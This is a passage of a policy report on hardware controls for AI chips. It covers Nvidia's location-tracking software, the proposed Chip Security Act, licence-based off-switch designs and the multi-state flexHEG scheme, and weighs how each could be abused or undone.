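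Other critics consider the bill too weak. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits would give owners time to move incriminating items off-site before inspectors arrived, and that a year is too long to wait. Even perfect tracking would not show who was using a chip. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

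By early November 2026, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed it and two related measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Negotiators needed approval from senior lawmakers to keep all three measures in the final package, and the last of them gave it on 3 December, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources said the bills had changed very little.

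As of 4 December, the negotiators had not published the text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. Until the text is public, outsiders cannot be sure whether it still contains the 2025 plan to study further mechanisms or the safeguard against disabling chips.

### An extension in plain sight

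Less than a year passed between the optional dashboard and the requirement for foreign providers.

| | December 2025 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tool | Any data-centre operator that wants it | Neoclouds outside the US must; others may |
| Nvidia's stated purpose | Keeping chips healthy and in full use | Also preventing smuggling |
| Who benefits from the results | The operator | The operator and US government auditors |
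| Power to change or disable a chip | None | None announced |

This looks like function creep. A provider in Malaysia that installed the agent in May to watch for overheating would now have to use it to satisfy a foreign government. Nvidia had presented the tool as acceptable because it was optional, but customers lost that choice while the software stayed much the same. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes that the tool's new use differs from its official marketing. Companies that rent chips from a neocloud have even less say, because the provider decides what to install on the servers they share.

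However, Koops's definition requires the change to be imperceptible, and journalists reported this one the same day. The aim was not new either. Congress had debated location checks since May 2025, the White House called for the government to explore them that July, and news reports had linked Nvidia's tool to smuggling before its release. A provider that followed the news could have anticipated the change. The tool also still only reports and doesn't block any computation, although what it reports could lead the Commerce Department to refuse a provider its next export licence.

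Nvidia extended the tool openly, but it did not have to persuade anyone first. BT, by contrast, had a hearing before a judge ordered it to use Cleanfeed against Newzbin2. As a private company, Nvidia could change its conditions of sale without a hearing, and its foreign customers could not vote for the members of Congress who were pressuring the company.

Nvidia's December post emphasised the uses that customers would like and left it to journalists to report the location checks. When a tool can serve both a company's customers and a government, customers should probably assume from the start that the government will want it.

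### Who could end the tracking

For now, Nvidia could end its requirement with an announcement. Neoclouds could then uninstall the agent, an ordinary program on their servers, without a signed update or a new chip. The tool would therefore be much easier to remove than a firmware restriction.

A neocloud that wanted to leave earlier could uninstall the agent at any time, but it would risk its relationship with Nvidia, which supplies its chips. Complaining to its own government might not help much either, since neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department answers to that government.

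Nvidia's decision might also make little difference. If the Commerce Department had come to expect location records from anyone applying for an export licence, providers would keep the software to get chips. The department could drop this expectation without asking Congress. The Townhall article mentions the precedent of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip restrictions to countries around the world. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and moved to rescind it.

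The Chip Security Act would make tracking harder to undo. Nvidia could no longer drop it alone, and a new president could not rescind the statute. Congress would have to repeal it with another law, which the president could veto. The repeal could be included in the next annual defence bill, but only if the bill's negotiators agreed.

If the final law resembles the committee's version, the Commerce Department could still soften it considerably by accepting occasional audits instead of pings, or by deciding that a stricter method was not yet practicable. It could use the same discretion to move from audits to continuous tracking without a new vote in Congress.

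Nvidia may also be less willing to fight such laws than it was. Eastland reports that in 2025 it led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove another chip-export measure from the defence bill. A year later it asked Congress to put the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access into law. A company that already has to run a tracking system might prefer a law that makes its competitors do the same.

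If the requirement were repealed, officials would still have their records of who owned which chips and where, as with the register in MIRI's draft treaty. The chips would also keep the private keys that make location checks possible. A security expert at the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documents, the necessary key is already inside its processors. Owners use the same attestation features to protect confidential data, so they would have good reason to keep them.

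## Operating licences and off-switches in chips

Nvidia's tracking software can show an official that a chip is in the wrong country, but the chip will keep working there. A chip that needed an operating licence, a signed permission to run, would shut down wherever it was unless its owner kept renewing the licence.

Petrie has published two fairly detailed designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence check that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of copies of the check into the silicon, which would make it much harder to defeat and also to remove.

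### One licence, from application to expiry

In the firmware design, a licence is a small file that names one chip, carries its own serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. For a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second, that would be:

10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹ per second) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

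The process would work like this:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, by email or through a website. The regulator may also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for.
2. The regulator writes a licence for that chip and signs it with a private key. The owner loads the licence onto the chip.
3. When the chip starts up, it first checks that its firmware is genuine and then looks for a licence. The licence must match the chip's identity number, carry a valid signature and have a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before.
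4. The chip stores the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and starts work. Its allowance falls with every cycle.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing.

The chip itself never has to contact the regulator, so the system would work even in a data centre with no internet connection. If the owner switches the chip off partway through a licence, the rest of the allowance is lost.

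In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention that a licence could instead count electricity use or the amount of data a chip moves to and from its memory. They add that a chip without a licence could slow down rather than stop. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock extra functions on its chips.

### Who benefits from silence

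The kill switch that Nvidia promised it had not built would leave a chip "on" by default, running until it received an authenticated order to stop. Petrie rejects this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A licensed chip, by contrast, is "off" by default. Petrie compares it to a dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go of the handle.

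The two designs respond very differently when no message arrives:

| What happens | Chip that is on by default | Chip that is off by default |
|---|---|---|
| The owner disconnects it | Keeps working | Stops when its licence runs out |
| The issuer collapses | Keeps working | Stops when its licence runs out |
| A political faction captures the issuer | Works until a stop order reaches it | Works only as long as the faction renews its licence |
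| The issuer ignores the owner's letters | Keeps working | Stops when its licence runs out |
| A court forbids the issuer to act | Keeps working | Stops when its licence runs out |

The last row would create an odd problem for judges. A court that finds an agency abusing its powers will often order the agency to stop. But if the agency stopped issuing operating licences, every licensed chip would eventually shut down, including those of the company that had sued. The court would have to order the agency to keep signing licences and rely on it to obey.

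Abuse would also be harder to prove with licences than with an off-switch. A stop order is a signed message, which the owner can show to a judge or a journalist. An official who wants to shut down a licensed chip can withhold the renewal without sending any message, and can say for weeks that the application is under review.

Suppose that a company has 10,000 chips with 30-day licences, that it renews an equal number every day, and that the issuer suddenly closes:

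10,000 chips ÷ 30 days ≈ 333 chips lost per day

The company would have no working chips after a month. If it was using all 10,000 together to train a model, it would have problems from the first day.

Petrie proposes remedies for accidents and attacks. Licences could last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection, and couriers could carry them on storage devices if necessary. The issuer would keep backups of its keys in several places. These measures would not help an owner whose issuer had been captured or refused to renew the licence.

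Longer licences would help by giving an owner more time to find a lawyer or wait for an election. But they would give a smuggler the same extra time, and no sensible licence would last as long as a serious lawsuit. The PlayStation owners waited almost four years for an appeal court to revive their case.

On existing chips, the hardware might set a minimum. The most secure way to record used licences is to burn tiny fuses, and Petrie thinks that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, and a chip had 100 of them to last five years:

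5 × 365 days ÷ 100 licences ≈ 18 days per licence

Owners might also stockpile licences. Petrie lists this as an attack, because it would let them keep using their chips after a regulator had halted approvals, and suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. This makes sense against a reckless AI developer, but for an honest owner facing an abusive regulator, a reserve of signed licences would be about the best protection available, much like the miners' saved copies of Nvidia's driver 470.05.

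### From firmware to silicon

Petrie designed the firmware version to be deployed quickly. He estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that chips could be using it within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the necessary security features. The firmware would probably be simpler to develop than Nvidia's mining limit was, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of calculation it was doing. Governments could compel owners to install the update, or favour those who had installed it when they next applied to buy chips.

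The weakness is that the chip has only one lock. An attacker with physical access to the chip and expensive equipment might bypass it, although repeating this on thousands of chips would be difficult.

The embedded design would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, all over the chip. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. Each block would have its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, the owner sends it to the issuer, and the issuer returns a signature for it. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring.

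If an attacker defeated one block in Petrie's design, the others would still spoil the calculation. An attacker on a computer system usually needs to succeed only once. The design is meant to reverse this, since the attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie wants it to withstand attacks by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend and, more ambitiously, by a government that possesses the chips.

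The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent of the chip

Neither paper reports a prototype or a test. Petrie proposed a defence against each attack he could think of, which is a reasonable start, but hostile engineers have not yet tried to defeat a working version. Ansari calls the embedded version the most detailed design for a hardware off-switch and considers this kind of enforcement largely theoretical. It would need the cooperation of the leading chip designers, years of development, and more years before the new chips outnumbered the old ones. A flaw in the blocks could also stop authorised chips from running.

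### Getting rid of the switch

A manufacturer could remove the firmware lock. The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so a later version could omit the licence check or replace the key with a different regulator's. The chip loads its firmware before it looks for a licence, so even a chip that had run out of licences could presumably accept the new version. This would help owners if the issuer collapsed, but not if a government still wanted licensing, because the manufacturer would be unlikely to defy it.

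Dropping the licence check would come close to removing the control. The government could order another update to restore the check, but owners would no longer need licences to run their chips, so they could decline it unless the law or the need for security patches forced them to install it.

Nobody can update the wiring of a security block, so an embedded switch and the public key it uses to check licences would stay in the chip for life. A new government could not appoint a new issuer for these chips unless the old issuer handed over its private key. If someone destroyed every copy of that key, the chips would never work again.

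A government could repeal the licensing policy, but the chips would still need licences to run. The issuer could promise to approve every request, but it would have to stay open and keep signing licences for as long as anyone used the chips. If a parliament tried to lift the controls by abolishing the licensing office in the ordinary way, cutting its budget and dismissing its staff, the chips would stop working when their licences expired. If the office stayed open, a later government could start refusing renewals again.

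A permanent licence looks like a way out. In the firmware design, the regulator could sign a licence for 10¹⁸ cycles:

10¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 10⁹ per second) = 500 million seconds, or almost 16 years

That is far longer than most AI chips stay useful. The allowance would vanish when the chip was switched off, so the owner would need a separate licence for each restart. An owner with enough of these licences would, in practice, no longer depend on the regulator, as long as no later firmware update changed the rules.

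In the embedded design, allowances return to zero when the power goes off. The owner can't stockpile licences to restore them, because each licence answers a fresh random number. However generous the licence, the owner would need the issuer again after a power cut.

The issuer could come much closer to removing the control by publishing its private key. Petrie lists theft of the key as a threat because the thief could produce unlimited licences. If the issuer published it, every owner could do the same. Owners would still have to license their chips after each restart, but they could automate this on their own server, and no future government could change the key that those chips accept.

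Publishing the key would also unlock every smuggled or stolen chip that relied on it, so a government has good reason not to publish it early. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. This would also let an issuer release the keys for old chips while keeping control of new ones.

Designers could also build in an end date. One of Petrie's variants burns a fuse for each licence, and he calculates that 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. Once a block had used all its fuses, it presumably could not accept another licence, and the chip would be useless. A legislature that wanted the control to be removable could instead ask for a block that lets the chip run permanently after the last fuse is burned. Petrie does not propose this, and designers would have to include it before the chip was made.

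### What an issuer could ask for

Firmware licensing would be easy to extend. Petrie writes that one more update could introduce finer controls over how owners use their chips. For the embedded version, he suggests that future licences could permit only particular AI models or approved kinds of work, and that the blocks could log what the chip had done. Those features would have to be in the silicon from the start, because a plain on/off block could not be changed later to recognise a model.

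But the issuer would not need it to, because the application form could already ask what the chip is for. If officials also asked which newspapers use the data centre, and refused licences to owners whose answers they disliked, they would have a tool for political control without changing the chip. The limits on a simple off-switch therefore come almost entirely from the rules for issuing licences, which Petrie leaves outside the scope of the embedded design.

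O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip designers could also use these controls to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who buy gaming cards in bulk to train AI. Petrie would rather keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions because of their conflicts of interest, but he would let them deliver the licences.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless use of on-chip controls could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. They call for limits on how outsiders get information from chips and how they may use it, and want the controls to focus on the few companies that develop frontier models. They consider who should issue licences mainly a policy question, but suggest that engineers study systems in which several parties issue them jointly.

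They also want to give governments a set of optional tools, since nobody can foresee every future use. This is sensible engineering when hardware takes years to develop, but it makes the guardrails harder to write because the drafters would not know what they were guarding against.

Sastry and colleagues propose several safeguards for controls on computing in general:

- concentrate on chips designed for AI supercomputers and leave out consumer hardware as far as possible;
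- use methods that protect privacy;
- restrict computing in advance only for risks that justify it;
- review from time to time which technologies need controls;
- attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

Exempting consumer hardware would spare people's laptops, but many laptop owners also use services that run in large data centres. Procedural safeguards would matter most for licences. A law could require decisions within ten days, written reasons for any refusal, and automatic renewal while an owner appeals.

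These rights would not change how the chip works. If the issuer missed the ten-day deadline or ignored the renewal rule, the licence would still expire. If the chip were on by default, an official could not shut it off by failing to act. A licensing law would need to let someone else sign when the issuer wouldn't, such as a court with its own key, and the court would have to guard that key as carefully as the issuer guarded its own.

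### How much of this has to be in the chip

Ordinary software could serve many of the same purposes. Cloud companies can already suspend accounts, limit how many chips a customer uses or refuse to run unlicensed models, and Ansari classifies such measures as ready to use. The Center for AI Safety argues that even location checks need only a little extra software, because data-centre chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use. A government could later end such measures without leaving any control mechanism in the chips.

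Some proposals for on-chip controls accept imperfect security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that makes chips request periodic authorisation from the company that provides the computing power. The firmware is meant to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

Software controls fail against owners who keep the chips in their own buildings and are willing to break the law. Cloud customers can also move to a provider in a country with looser rules. O'Gara and colleagues think on-chip controls may be most valuable where governments can't rely on legal remedies. This applies much more to rival states and smugglers than to a company like Amazon.

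A government could reserve embedded switches for the riskiest exports and use software controls for everyone else. But nobody knows at the factory which chips smugglers will later obtain, which is a serious argument for putting the switch in every chip. Law-abiding owners, probably the great majority, would then have chips containing a device that their own government could never completely remove.

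### Representative Foster's licensing bill

Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, has wanted both tracking and an off-switch from the beginning. The plan he described to Reuters in 2025 would have tracked exported chips and stopped them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under the export controls. The Act covered only tracking, so, as Infobae points out, it would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it.

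Some technology policy experts warned that a tracking requirement could eventually lead to more intrusive on-chip controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the legislation would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. According to Infobae, each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

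The experts were right about the direction, but this would be a poor example of function creep because Foster had announced both parts of his plan before Congress saw either.

The licensing bill is still only a plan, and its effect would depend on details that neither Infobae nor Newsroom America reports. A single check before a chip first connects, like activating a new phone, would make stolen chips less useful but give officials little power over chips already in service. If licences expired, officials could shut down a working data centre by not answering its owner's request for renewal. The 2025 plan was tied to export controls, whereas a general requirement for advanced GPUs could apply to American companies at home.

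The bill's chances have improved. Foster's party, the Democrats, won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent has also increased support in both parties for stricter export controls. But members of Congress who want to know where chips are may not want anyone to be able to switch them off, and President Trump could veto the bill.

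Nvidia would probably oppose operating licences. In its 2025 campaign against kill switches, it argued that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". That argument would be somewhat weaker against a licence required by a public law, which would not be secret. Nvidia also warned that a single weakness could shut down hospitals and data centres. That warning would still apply, because chips could stop working if the licensing office stopped responding to requests.

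## Chip rules that several states must sign

An operating licence gives one office the power to stop a chip. In 2025 researchers published a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in a three-part report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The design would divide such power among several governments, all of which might have to sign before anyone could change what a chip may do. A government would then need its rivals' agreement to abuse the controls, but also to end an abuse.

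### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two components to an AI chip. One is a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the chip and the outside world and can see the instructions and data passing between them. Its design would be open source, so anybody could inspect it for backdoors. The other is a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to break in, a detection system would erase the secret keys inside and could also ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

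To enforce a limit on training, the guarantee processors would have to know how many operations went into a model. This is awkward because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would count its own work twice:

Correct total: 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000

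Total with double counting: 2,000 + (2,000 + 1,000) = 5,000

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this by giving each chip its own entry in a log that travels with the data. They estimate that a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, a small amount compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large cluster already exchange. The processors could then certify that a model took fewer than, say, 10²⁴ operations without revealing the exact number.

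Many other rules would be much harder to check. A chip can't detect whether someone looking for weaknesses in a computer system wants to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that chips may be unable to check every rule by themselves for some time. They suggest that chips could block the most dangerous kinds of training outright, while developers could share safety test results for other powerful models.

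### Reporting on the rules or enforcing them

Governments could use this hardware in two ways. The first is a verification-based agreement, in which states would agree on norms and use the chips to prove that they were keeping to them. If one state stopped complying, the others would retaliate, probably by abandoning the norms as well. Such an agreement would be easy to undo, because the chips would not block any computation.

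Under a ruleset-based agreement, the guarantee processors would stop forbidden computations and accept a new ruleset only if the approvers, the states or blocs whose consent the agreement requires, had signed it. Aarne and Petrie consider it an advantage that no government could suddenly abandon the rules. A country able to make its own AI chips could still leave gradually by producing ordinary ones, which would give the others time to react.

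### How the approvers would change a rule

The details are in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie's report. Their basic arrangement has three parts:

1. Every approver must sign an update before chips will accept it.
2. Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months. If the owner has not installed a newer one by then, the chip locks.
3. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

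Unanimity is meant to ensure that new rules reflect real agreement about risks and not one group's political aims. But the approver least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be, and each additional approver would lengthen negotiations. Smaller states might share one signature as a bloc.

The expiry date forces owners to keep up with the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps one month for the earliest firmware, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly, and longer lifetimes later. Extensions exist because without them a failed negotiation would lock every chip, and any approver could threaten to cause this to extract concessions.

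Rollback protection would stop owners from reinstalling older, looser rules, even ones that all the approvers had once signed. Without it, an owner could install a stricter version, get an attestation that the chip was running it, and then reinstall the old one. A government could still delay its own update until everyone else had installed theirs, and for a short time it would have the only chips able to break the new rule. If the approvers wanted the old rules back, they would all have to sign them again as a new update.

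Governments could also cheat through extensions. If one signature were enough to extend a version, a government could publicly sign a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, or making chips attest to the version they are running. Approvers could also keep their private keys inside guarantee processors that will not sign two conflicting versions, although the details need further research.

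### One bad rule and three approvers

The example below follows an abusive rule through this procedure. It assumes three approvers, all of whom must agree to a change and any two of whom can grant an extension. Aarne and Petrie do not work through such a case, so the outcomes are inferred from the arrangement they describe, except where the example cites their report.

In a hypothetical case, three states, North, East and West, must approve the chip rules. After a wave of terrorist attacks, all three sign version 13, which stops chips everywhere from training models on the writings of an armed movement in East. The movement later gives up violence and becomes East's main opposition party, so the unchanged ban is now political censorship.

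East's government also wants to ban a second party's writings. North and West refuse to sign, so the proposal fails, as the designers intended.

North and West then write version 14, which drops the original ban. East refuses to sign, so no chip will accept it. Version 13 is due to expire at the end of March, and North and West could end it simply by not extending it. But then every chip would lock, including their own. They therefore sign an extension, and another one three months later. If the dispute lasts five years:

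5 years × 4 extensions a year = 20 extensions

North and West would have signed all 20 to preserve a rule they opposed, while East would not have had to sign anything. Under MIRI's two-member council, one member could also veto a repeal, but the other would not have to keep renewing the rule.

If only North objected to the ban, East and West could keep extending version 13 without its signature.

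Aarne and Petrie warn that two of the three approvers could also threaten to refuse an extension and let the rules expire unless the third gave in to their demands. Expiry would lock the two approvers' own chips as well as the third's, so the threat would be most credible if the two had a larger reserve of ordinary chips or had found a way around the controls.

East and West might avoid that sacrifice by secretly signing an extension and giving it only to their own data centres. North could not produce one with only its own signature. However, any chip would accept a copy of the file, so one leak could end the lockout unless the firmware supported extensions that work only on particular chips.

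Changing the number of signatures needed for an extension would only exchange one problem for another:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep a bad rule in force | Who can make all chips lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | Only all three together |
| 2 | Any two approvers | Any two approvers |
| 3 | Only all three together | Any one approver |

In general, if there are *n* approvers and an extension needs *e* signatures, then *n* − *e* + 1 approvers can block it by refusing. The number needed to extend and the number needed to block always add up to the same total:

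*e* + (*n* − *e* + 1) = *n* + 1

With three approvers the total is four. Making it harder to prolong a bad rule therefore makes it easier to shut down everyone's chips.

The approvers could instead give up their vetoes. In the main alternative that Aarne and Petrie consider, an update needs *k* out of *n* votes, and larger states may have more votes. If two out of three were enough, North and West could repeal the ban at once. But East and West could just as easily ban the writings of North's opposition, or slow down a type of chip that mainly North uses.

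A state would need *n* − *k* + 1 votes, two in this case, to be sure of blocking a change by itself. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block changes, which would give those states a veto again.

The approvers might also be able to dismantle the system with an update. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change who must sign later ones and how many signatures they need, so the approvers could presumably sign a last update that allowed every computation and ended the expiry dates. An off-switch embedded in the silicon could not be removed that way. But East would have to sign the last update too, and North and West could not remove East from the list of approvers without East's signature.

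### A minimum that nobody can take away

When their rules expired, chips could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking. This ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would permanently permit some computations. It might allow any computation on a small enough cluster, and specific tasks that the authorities had approved as safe, such as answering questions with a tested model.

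This would considerably change the dispute over version 13. North and West could refuse to extend it, and the ban would lapse with the rest of the ruleset at the end of March. Hospitals could keep using approved models, and small laboratories could train on whatever they liked. Large training runs would stop everywhere, including in East, whose government would then have a reason to negotiate.

If only North objected, East and West could still extend version 13. But an owner would probably have to load each extension onto its chips, and might be able to avoid version 13 by declining to do so and letting the chips fall back to the baseline. A university with a small cluster could then train a model on the banned writings without any government's signature. This would not be practical for a company that trained frontier models.

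The baseline would also make a lockout less harmful, because East and West could interrupt North's frontier research but not its use of approved models. Aarne and Petrie think major states would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

They consider a baseline ruleset very challenging for early versions of the technology. A chip would need to verify that it was in a small cluster with only a slow connection to the outside world. The permissions would also have to be right from the start, because the approvers could not force owners to replace them. If researchers later discovered that an approved model was dangerous, owners could keep running it. A generous baseline would allow too much, while a very strict one would be little better than locking the chips.

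### Rules about later rules

David Dalrymple, who came up with the original flexHEG concept, wanted each ruleset to limit what later rulesets could contain. For example, a ruleset could forbid any update that made chips report their owners' activities to the authorities. If this worked, it would protect strongly against function creep, because the approvers could not get around it even if they all agreed.

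Petrie and colleagues think it is probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, and precise definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that no update could change, so any mistakes in it would be permanent. Fairness between states would be especially hard to define. A ban on rules that single out a country would not block a rule that slowed a particular chip design, even if only one country used that design. Even if engineers solved all this, the governments in charge might not agree to limit their own powers.

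A ratchet, which allows rules only to become more permissive, would be easier to build. The simplest way is to make updates optional, so that owners could install new versions that gave them more freedom and ignore the rest.

With this kind of ratchet, North, East and West could not have imposed version 13 on chips already in use, even if all three had agreed. Chips would have no expiry date, so nobody could lock them by withholding an extension. But if the ban had been in the firmware when the chips left the factory, removing it would take a looser update signed by all three, and East could refuse to sign for as long as the chips lasted. A ratchet therefore protects owners well against abuses that begin later, but makes any abuse present from the start hard to undo.

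The approvers might also find ways around a voluntary ratchet. They could put stricter rules in new chips, as new PlayStations came with firmware that could not run Linux. Or they could bundle a restriction with something owners wanted, such as permission for larger training runs in return for reporting each chip's location. Rollback protection would then prevent owners who regretted the trade from reinstalling the old version.

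A ratchet would also stop governments from fixing security flaws against an owner's wishes, or from responding to a newly discovered danger. Aarne and Petrie can imagine using one after a serious AI incident, when governments might begin with very strict rules and relax them as they learned which computations were safe. But one approver's veto would do the most damage then, because nearly everything people wanted to do with the chips would depend on later permissions.

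As a compromise, a negotiator could suggest requiring three signatures to add a rule but only two to remove one. Petrie and Aarne mention that different types of update could need different numbers of signatures, although they do not propose this split. Under this split, North and West could repeal the ban over East's objection. They could also remove a safety rule that East relied on, so East might not accept the arrangement. The chip would have to detect that an update only loosened the rules, which is easy if the update raises a numerical limit and hard if it rewrites the program that checks computations.

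### Protection for states and protection for citizens

All three parts of the report rest on the belief that advanced AI might be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and they acknowledge the potential for abuse. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, not in people's phones and computers, and would limit any agreement to real threats to international security. States could write protections into their laws or constitutions. If some chips needed operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so an owner's chips would stop only if all of those states refused.

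The last idea would help an owner who has fallen out with a single government, but it would be less useful if the owner's government could seize the building or punish anyone who used a foreign licence.

Requiring multiple signatures has a similar limitation, because it protects governments only from one another. If North must sign, it can stop East from using the chips to censor North's newspapers. But if all three governments want to suppress the same leaked documents, the requirement doesn't protect journalists. Aarne and Petrie describe unanimous rules as the product of international consensus, but a consensus among a few governments may leave out most of the people subject to the rules.

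Verification-based agreements are safer in this respect, since the chips could not block anything. Owners would know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful demand. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a government could compel owners to provide proof, but it would have to use ordinary legal powers, which owners could challenge where courts are independent. They conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea would be to use the chips for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments from owners, and to have no forced updates.

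They also argue that governments convinced of such a danger would impose oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make that oversight more private and multilateral. This is a fair argument for requiring several states to sign rather than one, but a weaker argument for enforcing rules on the chip, because the same hardware could only verify compliance.

### If one state escapes the rules

The veto would be even more dangerous if one of the states holding it were no longer bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might secretly discover a flaw that let it free many of its chips from the rules at once. It could then withhold its signature to stop the other states from loosening the rules on theirs.

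Suppose East does this. North and West can keep their chips running, because an extension needs only two signatures, but the chips still enforce the old limits. To escape those limits, the two governments would have to find a flaw themselves or produce ordinary chips, while East could train whatever it liked. If extensions needed all three signatures, East could shut down its rivals' chips as well. Aarne and Petrie concede that the mere possibility of such an escape could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many key states.

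Their simple model of a race between two powers shows why this matters. It gives continued cooperation a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. A government gains by breaking the agreement if:

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of winning has to exceed:

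1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

If the limits were only verified, the other side could abandon them as soon as it noticed the violation, which would keep the cheat's chance of winning closer to one half. An enforced ruleset might keep the other side restricted while the cheat pulled ahead, and the cheat's chance could then rise above 74 per cent. Whether cheating is attractive depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough.

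Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable if they addressed the risks and the verification worked. The one serious drawback they see is that states would still have many unrestricted chips, so they could start a dangerous race immediately if the agreement collapsed. An enforced ruleset is hard to undo, which would prevent such a sudden collapse but could also trap states that had kept to the rules.

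### How close anyone is to building it

The part of flexHEG that counts signatures is simple. Petrie and Aarne provide a short program that uses standard cryptography to check whether enough authorised parties have signed an update. The enclosure, the guarantee processor and the programs that would detect forbidden computations are much further from completion.

An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), predicted that a concerted research effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The 2025 report mentions one prototype, which measures a chip's power consumption. Those measurements could help identify what kind of work a chip is doing, but the prototype is far from a sealed processor that enforces rules agreed by several states.

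In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG's verification functions as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. A related proposal would require several parties to sign off on each large training run. He rated it as speculative and said no prototype existed. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who the signatories should be, or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. He also noted that the published work had not addressed how much the guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all of the chip's communications.

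*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about the engineering and argues that adoption is the main obstacle to hardware controls. It suggests that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones, and that public funds could pay for trials in places such as health services. Adoption may be the main obstacle for simple attestation, which some chips already support. For chips that enforce a complicated ruleset against a hostile government, Ansari's assessment is more convincing because no tested versions of the main components exist yet.

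Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. If manufacturers built it into their chips, however, they estimated that it would take one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the fastest

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the slowest

Even if a manufacturer had started when the report appeared in April 2025, it would not have completed the change before the end of 2028. Adding or replacing parts in existing servers, such as the card that connects a chip to the network, could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme to develop this for $10 million to $100 million. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly backed research programme.

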